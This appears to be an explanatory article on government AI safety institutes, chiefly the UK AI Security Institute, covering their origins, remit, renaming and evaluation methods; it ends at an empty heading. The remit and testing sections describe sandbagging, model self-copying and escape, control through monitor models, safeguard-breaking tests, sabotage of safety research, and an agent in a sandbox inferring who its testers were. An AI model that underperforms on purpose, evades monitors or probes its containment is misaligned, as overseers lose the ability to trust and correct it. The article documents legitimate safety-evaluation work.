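# AI safety institutes in government and their relation to academic governance researchers

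## What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence systems, studies their risks and advises ministers about them. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and the United States and Japan followed within months. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK by late 2026. Most of the institutes have no legal power over the companies whose systems they test, so they rely on voluntary access that a company could withdraw.

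Academic governance researchers, a loose community at universities and closely linked research centres, study how AI should be governed. Ideas, staff and grant money pass between them and the institutes, which raises the question of how independently each group can judge the other.

### Frontier models and how to test them

The institutes concentrate on frontier models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British definition of these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and translating a contract. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers keep changing, and a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department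 for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the policy paper that founded the UK institute, acknowledges that the term is contested and extends the remit slightly to include single-task systems that could do great harm.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, safeguards being the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers might set the model to break into a deliberately weak computer network and score how far it gets, or put dangerous questions to it and count how often it answers. The founding paper named four areas for the first British evaluations:

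- help that a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers
- harm to society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of safeguards
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament that, in the institute's tests of frontier models, the length of the cyber tasks that models finished reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). That is roughly a fivefold rise each year, and most of the newest models were well above the trend.

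An evaluation in this sense has no pass mark. The department wrote that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would bear no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. This is partly for a technical reason. A test can show that a model can do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. Variengien and Martinet (2024) add in *AI Safety Institutes* that people can give a model new tools after the test, so a reassuring result may soon stop being true.

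Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix a weakness or hold the model back. If a tester finds the same weakness a month after release, the public is already exposed to the risk. Testing before release is difficult for outsiders because only the developer has the model.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 most of the people who knew how frontier models behaved worked for the companies that built them. Until late that year, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies usually briefed officials on the risks of their own models. According to the department's founding paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the large developers, which shared no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that AI companies could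 not "mark their own homework".

That complaint would justify any independent tester, including a university laboratory or an audit firm if the companies gave it access. But a state can add secret knowledge. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which published instructions fail, and governments keep much of that secret. The department made this argument in 2023, and Variengien and Martinet repeated it a year later. It seems the best reason to put testers inside government, though it applies only to work that touches national security.

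Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before writing rules for it. According to its founding paper, the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The paper also mentions that competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell one another about safety, and that a public body might pass such information between them. University researchers were independent but had very little access. The department conceded that the development of advanced AI was too often out of their reach, and promised that the institute would help to involve them.

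### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced with £100 million in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It moved quickly by civil service standards. The think tank CFG estimates in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the taskforce published its first progress report 81 days after Hogarth became chair, by which time it had recruited well-known academics as research leads.

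The taskforce was supposed to research AI safety, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. When the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the institute kept only the safety research, and the government left the other two jobs with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This separated the people testing the models from those promoting their use, although both groups still answered to the same minister.

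The UK government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of a two-day international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the companies present agreed to independent testing of their latest models. The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, the prime minister broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. The institute kept testing models through the move, and in October ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national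 defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation.

The United States announced its own institute in the same week as the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It started with $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan set one up in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to form a network of institutes. Two months later, Variengien and Martinet noted that four of the signatories, France, Italy, Germany and Australia, had not yet announced an institute. South Korea and Canada founded theirs in November 2024, France and India followed in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

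### The definition

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most useful definition. It examines the British, American and Japanese bodies, which it calls the first wave, and finds that all three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

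In this definition, "technical" means that engineers and scientists make up the core of the staff, and that they run experiments more than they write policy papers. "Government" distinguishes an institute from the non-profit groups that were already testing models in late 2022 and early 2023. The mandate for advanced AI safety excludes other areas of state AI policy, such as employment and the use of algorithms in courts. Araujo and colleagues think a wider remit would have slowed the institutes down in a field where the object of study changes every few months.

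The institutes' lack of regulatory powers might be a defining trait or just a result of how new they are. Araujo and colleagues write that governments have "typically" not granted such powers "so far", and they offer reasons for leaving things that way. An institute that can only test and advise can stay small and hire quickly, without the fairness procedures and political fights that come with the power to punish. Yet they also suspect that companies cooperate with an institute partly because they expect tougher measures from the government if they refuse. If so, an institute without powers of its own still relies partly on the state's, and companies would have less reason to cooperate if they stopped expecting legislation.

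Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical work on measuring and reducing risk. The UK institute, for instance, has studied safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has also published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Through their work on standards, the institutes try to influence what companies and other governments do. Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing a guideline and setting it as an official rule. The US body was developing a guideline when it issued draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. Cooperation covers agreements between institutes, the international summits and efforts to establish what scientists agree on. Evaluations contribute to all three functions, because a good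 test is a research result that could become a standard and that two governments can compare notes on.

The British founding paper divides the work differently, into evaluations, foundational research and the exchange of information. It leaves out standards, which fits the British arrangement, where the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, leads a separate hub for AI standards. The scheme of Araujo and colleagues applies better across countries, but it describes the institutes' assigned tasks more than their completed work. When they wrote in October 2024, only the UK had published substantial evaluation work. Japan's institute had announced that it would conduct no research and development of its own and planned to draw on others' tests.

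### Who can compel, who pays and who may publish

Several other kinds of organisation do work that looks much like an institute's, and three questions help to tell them apart.

An AI safety institute can only ask a company for documents or changes, whereas a regulator can demand them and impose fines. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization cannot compel companies either, and their rules bind a company only when a law or contract refers to them. Private evaluators, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, also lack the power to compel, and they have no government backing. A company's own safety team doesn't need that power because it works on the model every day, but its weakness is that it reports to the people who want to release the product.

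Unlike its private counterparts, the institute is funded by taxpayers, so it does not depend on clients to survive, though it does need a minister's support. Private evaluators rely on donations or fees, and the fees may come from the developers they examine. AI companies fund their own safety teams and can shrink them.

The UK institute is less free to publish its findings than one might expect of a public body. It promised in its founding paper to share them "as appropriate", provided that sharing was safe and secure. In practice, companies' commercial secrets and the state's security secrets limit what it can publish. Other organisations vary in their freedom to publish. A company decides what its safety team may publish, and a private evaluator that depends on a developer for access usually has to accept that developer's terms, while standards bodies exist to publish. The institute can,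 however, tell ministers what it may not tell the public, through a channel that private testers do not routinely have.

### The main bodies and the hard cases

The following table lists the main bodies as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Parent body | Founded | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | November 2023 | None |
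| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce | November 2023 | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | February 2024 | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with Nanyang Technological University as host | June 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | None |
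| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | May 2024 | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | None |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | November 2024 | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | None |

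The European Union's AI Office clearly differs from the other institutes. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It also has an AI safety unit, evaluates models and represents the EU in the network of institutes. Araujo and colleagues class it as contemporary with the first wave of institutes but distinct from it. In September 2024, CFG argued that the office is not a safety institute at all, because it has regulatory powers and the broadest scope of any member of the network, and because the European Commission gave it an institute's duties only after designing it for another purpose. CFG also noted that, more than 100 days after its launch, the office still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist.

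The AI Office's slow hiring in its first summer is poor evidence about whether it is a safety institute, because a national institute could have hired just as slowly. Under the definition, however, its powers make it a regulator with something like a safety institute inside it. Whether that is a worse design is a separate question. CFG expected companies to find it hard to trust a tester that could also punish them, whereas Variengien and Martinet observed that the office has a legal guarantee of access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack.

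Singapore's safety institute is a borderline case of a government body. In May 2024 Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the state had set up two years earlier with a grant of S$50 million. A state agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, works with the centre. Whether the institute counts as part of government depends on whether the term requires civil servants to do the testing or only a state mandate and state funding. The second reading seems more sensible, since a private laboratory lacks that mandate and funding. Araujo and colleagues left the case open because they lacked information. CFG noted that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses) while the EU's office was still looking for staff.

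The US center fits the definition well enough, though it leans towards standards, one of the three functions. The government placed it in NIST, which was already publishing guidance on AI and had released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. NIST also planned model evaluations under a separate programme. Much of the center's early output related to standards, and its names since 2025 have included the word "standards". (The latest name also includes "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".) But from the start the center also planned to test models before their release, which standards bodies don't ordinarily do, and its guidelines are not binding.

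China had no single body equivalent to an AI safety institute when Araujo and colleagues surveyed it in September 2024. Some analysts treated the Chinese AI Safety Network as an equivalent, but the survey found little government involvement in it. Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website, or whether its members would have done the same work without it. The government was more clearly involved in TC260, a standards committee that had published technical guidance for testing the output of generative AI systems. The guidance lists risks that would be familiar in Britain or the United States, such as ethnic discrimination and leaks of trade secrets, as well as less familiar ones, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The committee also told companies to watch for longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people,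 copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it prescribed no particular measures against them.

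## What the institutes are charged with doing

No act of Parliament defines the remit of the UK's AI Security Institute. Ministers set it in policy papers and letters and can change it the same way, as they did in February 2025. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it divides its work into "technical research" and "global impact". The technical research involves tracking how AI is developing, measuring the risks to national security and public safety, and working on remedies. The global impact work involves dealing with AI developers, policymakers and allied governments. Combining the two is a little awkward because a good measurement can take months, while ministers may need advice within days.

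### The technical remit

The fullest account of the technical work is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025. The institute chooses what to study by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to work on the remedy. A biased hiring program fits the last two criteria poorly, because it can use ordinary software and universities and regulators can study it without state secrets. The agenda therefore focuses mostly on weapons, hacking and loss of control, though it also covers some slower harms to society.

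The cyber team's main uncertainty is who will be able to attack what. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's authority on cyber defence, to identify attacks that could do serious damage, and then works out which abilities a model would need to help with them. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests of such abilities. AI could create new adversaries for the government if it lets beginners break into a power company, rather than only speeding up people who could already do so. The institute therefore planned studies comparing less skilled people using an AI model with others using only the internet. It also looks for areas where AI helps defenders more than attackers, and studies ways to give defenders privileged access.

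The institute says much less about chemical and biological misuse. Its agenda lists the subject as "dual-use science", meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons, and withholds the details. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of publications, gives some idea of what the team does for government. In October 2026 the institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a government gains less from having developers vet users of these tools. Another study that month found that filtering training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, whose parameters anyone can download, though further training might undo it.

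The AI Security Institute has had a team working on crime since early 2025. The team works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study what AI adds to the help criminals can already find on the internet or the dark web, so that police and policymakers know which crimes to prepare for. In one early exercise, the institute gave several models a large set of criminal requests, including one for advice on hiding embezzlement from auditors, and counted how often the models gave substantial help. As the institute acknowledged, this measured only whether a model complied with a single written request, so a model that complied might still be of little use in committing a crime.

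Several teams work on loss of control. The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could get round its restrictions and whether it would try. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which traces a disaster back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The team has also broken down a model's ability to copy itself across the internet into smaller skills and written 50 tasks to measure them. One of its main concerns is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. Sandbagging matters for every other team too, because if a model hid its skill at hacking or biology, the institute's advice on those subjects would be wrong.

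The control team studies how to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted, for example by having a second model monitor it. The team concentrates on AI systems used inside the AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. The alignment team works on the harder problem of building systems that do not try to cause harm in the first place. According to the agenda, nobody knows a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable systems from circumventing safeguards. The practical issue for a government is whether the technical fixes will be ready before the systems that need them, which the institute did not promise.

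The safeguards team attacks models' defences to find out how far officials can rely on a company's assurance that its model will refuse dangerous requests. Such assurances are least reliable for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. In 2025 the institute was still trying to find out whether there were feasible ways to prevent this.

Two teams study people as well as models. The human influence team runs experiments on persuasion, on the one-sided emotional bonds that users form with chatbots, and on influence that people do not notice. From the results, a government can learn how easily AI could shift opinion or foster dependence across a population. The societal resilience team, which the institute described as new for 2025, studies what happens when many businesses and households adopt AI. Testing one model would not reveal that many AI agents, reacting to one another,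 could unsettle a market, so the team planned to collect data on how people use AI, conduct interviews and make field observations. Its concerns include overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs and the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

The institute also has staff who check the quality of its measurements and others who specialise in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out the most a model can do. Without elicitation, the institute would tend to underestimate models' abilities when reporting to ministers. The division of labour has changed slightly since the agenda came out. By 2026 the institute was publishing its attacks on safeguards and its tests for misaligned behaviour under one label, "Red Team", and had added "Model Transparency", which covers whether people will still be able to oversee AI systems as they improve.

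### What advising means in practice

The agenda sets out three ways for research to have an effect. The institute briefs decision-makers in the UK and abroad, turns findings into shared practices and standards, and tells developers about weaknesses so they can fix them. Most of this happens in private. The public part ranges from reports on the state of the technology to a letter that a prime minister read out to MPs.

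The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the most general kind of advice to policymakers, industry leaders and the public. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields that include cyber, chemistry and biology. The direction and speed of change can help a minister decide how much to spend on cyber defence or how soon a law might be needed. A single model's score is of little use for this, since newer models will probably have overtaken it before any policy takes effect.

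Ministers then pass the findings on to businesses. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to business leaders in April 2026, cited the institute's tests in warning that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. The institute has no authority over a supermarket's computer security, but a minister's letter may get the attention of the supermarket's board.

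The institute's work on technical practice comes closer to making policy. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute argued that progress in AI had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. This is awkward for the institute, which is known for testing models shortly before release, because such tests come too late to prevent harm inside the company during development.

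The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to agree with them on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. This approach is quick and uses the developers' own knowledge. But a company can delay the process by declining to take part, and the resulting practices are likely to be ones the companies find acceptable.

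Institutes also advise government through appointments. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Someone in both posts can tell policy officials about the institute's findings without waiting for a report.

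### The letter to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute's most prominent advice so far concerns the use of AI to build AI. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 explains that AI agents at the leading companies now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities. Recursive self-improvement would occur if AI took over the whole process and each system built a better successor without human involvement. The institute adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

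The day before, its directors had written to Burnham on the same subject. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise and restrain it if development continued as it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

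The directors also wrote about the trend in cyber tasks that the AI minister had described to Parliament in September. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, they put the earlier doubling time at eight months, against under five by February 2026. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months and about 28-fold if it doubled every five. However, these figures come from a narrow set of cyber tasks and give only limited support to the claim that AI may outrun human control, which the directors presented as their own judgement.

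Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the select committees of the House of Commons, and read two passages aloud. He added that the prospect of AI building more capable AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to the institute. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Byrne (2026), one of the MPs present, shows that they were Burnham's own. The scientists' qualification, "highly uncertain", was lost between the letter and the news report, which could have happened without anyone intending to mislead.

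The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what Burnham did next. He had the institute publish the letter, announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly
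- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact". The institute now has to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. None of these measures gave the institute power over companies.

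The letter's main effect was probably to give scientific authority and a public occasion to a change of policy already under way. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and he told the committee that his intervention came from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from the institute. Byrne pointed out that the principles echoed a parliamentary report published two weeks earlier.

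### "Safety", "security" and the new names

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. In 2023 the British government used "AI safety" more broadly, to mean understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including psychological and economic harms. "AI security" often has the narrower technical meaning of protecting AI systems themselves from theft and tampering.

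Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used "security" in yet another sense when he renamed the UK institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) defined its focus as serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also kept in its remit risks that might come from the models themselves, with no malicious person involved, which an engineer would call a safety problem. "Security" in the institute's name therefore means protecting the country and its people from severe harm by AI, whether or not there is an attacker. This definition covers a system that escapes its operators' control, but not one that ranks job applicants unfairly.

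Kyle explained the change by saying that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been growing for 18 months, that the public expected such a body to deal with serious threats, and that the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks. The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well, though Kyle did not mention one in his letter. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris.

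That June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following table compares the two changes.

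| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Work on bias; freedom of speech declared outside the remit | "Safety" from the name; fairness and responsible AI from the terms for research partners |
| Kept | Weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards, manipulation, loss of control | Voluntary testing, guidelines, cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed | Assessment of foreign rivals' systems; a brief to resist foreign regulation of American technology |

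The entries under "dropped" need some qualification. The UK institute's founding paper had listed bias among the subjects of its first evaluations, so removing it was a real cut. Freedom of speech had not been on that list, and Kyle's mention of it reads more like a promise to stay out of the debate about it. In March 2025 the American government had already removed fairness from the terms for outside researchers working with its institute and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias" instead.

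The American center's second renaming, in autumn 2026, followed Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" and seems to have been mainly a change of wording. In October the AI Security Institute still called the center a fellow technical authority and a partner in its work on frontier models.

### Everyday harms

The British change drew immediate criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was alarmed that ministers had expressly removed bias from the remit. He warned that a wide range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute might now go unaddressed. People who share this concern worry about harms such as a system wrongly flagging benefit claimants as fraudsters. No single case is a national emergency, but the cases add up, and the concern does not depend on forecasts about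 future models.

Kyle answered that other parts of his department were handling the matter. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. These programmes may be useful, but neither is a team of government scientists with early access to frontier models. The disagreement is therefore about whether studying bias requires such a team.

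The institute probably doesn't need to do most audits for bias itself. A university can audit a hiring program or a released chatbot without security clearance, whereas very few people can judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work. The institute also pays its scientists less than the private sector does, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so it would struggle to replace any it moved to work that others can do. This argument is weaker for unreleased models, because outsiders can't find bias in them until they are released.

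Defenders of the narrower remit can also point out that research on society continued. The societal resilience team started work in the year of the renaming. Over the following months, the institute published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and, in *Science*, on how AI persuades people. It also described its efforts against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2026 it added work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work.

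Even so, social research is a modest part of the institute's output. Of the posts that the AI Security Institute listed between January and October 2026, two are labelled "Human Influence" and at least ten are about cyber-attack or defence. Blog posts are a crude measure of effort, and cyber abilities were rising unusually fast that year. But most of the remaining social topics concern serious crime or how chatbots affect their users' beliefs and habits. Discrimination by the ordinary systems that decide on jobs, loans and benefits is not on the list, so Birtwistle's complaint about bias still holds, though his wider fear for social research has proved partly wrong.

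## How an institute tests a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on its tests to advise ministers. Its hardest test of hacking ability so far uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. That evaluation followed the usual stages, from choosing a risk to reporting the findings, although the details differ for subjects like biology or persuasion.

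### Choosing the risk and the model

An evaluation begins with something officials need to know. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Officials then needed to know whether a model could also take over a well-defended network. The Last Ones could not show this, and a test that models can already finish is little use for measuring how much better their successors are. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute therefore built a series of harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on them.

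The institute also has to decide which models to test. In October 2024 AISI wrote that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day. It tests models both before and after release, as it announced in an early policy paper, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. For Zero Energy it chose three OpenAI models. From oldest to newest, they were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI supplied but had not yet released. The institute expects to test other companies' models later.

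### Building the tasks with experts

The quickest kind of test is a list of questions. Testers put hundreds of them to a model and a program scores the answers, but this measures knowledge better than the ability to do a job. For hacking, the institute first relied on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of data in a deliberately vulnerable system. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the public challenges were no longer enough because they were too simple and unrealistic, and seldom included the monitoring that a real attacker would face. The institute began to build its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

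Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

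In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the model to find. They left it out of Zero Energy, which made the test more realistic but meant nobody could be sure beforehand that a solution existed. If every model had failed, the institute would not have known whether the models were too weak or the network was too secure for anyone to breach.

### Elicitation and repeated runs

The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, a process called elicitation. They connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and choose its next step. They also set a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With the developer's agreement, they test it without the usual cyber safeguards, because if the model refuses to hack, they can't measure how well it could. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments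 in July 2025.

In Zero Energy, the institute told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no hints. It acknowledged that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, so even a careful test probably underestimates what a determined group could do with a model.

Chance affects what a model writes, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, and they choose the number of repeats by weighing precision against time and money. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. For use when time or money is short, the institute has released optstop, a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

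### Scoring, reading and reporting

Scoring a cyber range is straightforward because the model either gains control of the network or does not. A long written answer about, say, a laboratory procedure is much harder to score. Testers often use a second model to grade these answers, so they also have to test the grader. In 2025 the institute published a statistical method for doing so.

Testers can't tell from a score, even a reliable one, how the model got it, so they read transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, far more than a person could read closely, so the institute has built software to help find the passages worth reading. Zorz reports that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not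 seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It may matter more to a government than the score, because it suggests that the models can deal with defences that have no ready-made attack.

The institute then shares its findings with the developer and officials, and sometimes with the public. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies also use them in release decisions.

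After Zero Energy, the NCSC warned every organisation in the country that progress in frontier models had changed how they should calculate risk (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Officials also use the results to improve the government's own defences. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes how a joint centre is trying out frontier models to protect public bodies, citing the institute's evaluations of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

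### Inspect

The institute runs its evaluations with Inspect, its own software for testing language models. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a scorer, and a "solver" that determines how the model goes about the tasks, including its prompts and tools. Because these parts are separate, a tester can replace the model and leave everything else unchanged, which makes comparisons between models fairer. The tester could also keep the model and change only the tools to find out how much of a score depends on elicitation.

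AISI released Inspect to the public in spring 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. It later added Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, and a toolkit for sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments where an AI agent can run code without reaching other systems. In June 2026 the institute made more of its research software public.

A university team that wants to test an AI agent can use Inspect, which is free, instead of writing its own code to connect the agent to tools, contain it and record its actions. Using Inspect also makes results easier to check, since another group can run the same test and look for the reason if its score differs. An AI company can run the institute's public tests on a new model before anyone outside the company has seen it.

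Publishing a test can make it less reliable. The questions and answers may end up in the text used to train later models, and a high score may then only show that a model has memorized them. This gives the institute good reason to keep some tests private, in addition to the security reasons for withholding tests about weapons. Outsiders can inspect the software used to run a private test, but they cannot repeat the test.

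### What each kind of test can show

A capability test measures what a model can do. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can break into that network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. A failure does not establish an upper bound. It is also unclear how far a success carries over to other settings. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can predict its score on similar questions, but not whether it could attack a hospital.

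A safeguard test measures how well a model's defences hold when people try to get round them. A successful attack proves that the defences have a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find one with the time and methods they had. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports on a test of 22 models that involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model proved vulnerable. An attacker can usually try again, so even a safeguard that stops 28 attempts out of 29 may not hold. It is therefore more useful to report how much effort and skill an attack took than whether one succeeded.

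A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do, particularly when nobody has asked it to do harm. The testers may give it a simulated job and check whether it stays within its instructions. In April 2026 AISI described tests of whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. It has also studied how changes in a model's surroundings affect its tendency to act against its users' intentions.

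These are the hardest results to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Good behaviour could mean that the model is well behaved or that it knew it was being tested. The institute showed how much an agent can find out when it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside one of its sandboxes. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

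Testing time is also limited. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review, while Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. It concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. That seems right for behaviour, which may depend on long tasks that are hard to reproduce in a few days. It is less persuasive for capabilities, because a short test can establish that a model is dangerous.

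### From o1 to Mythos

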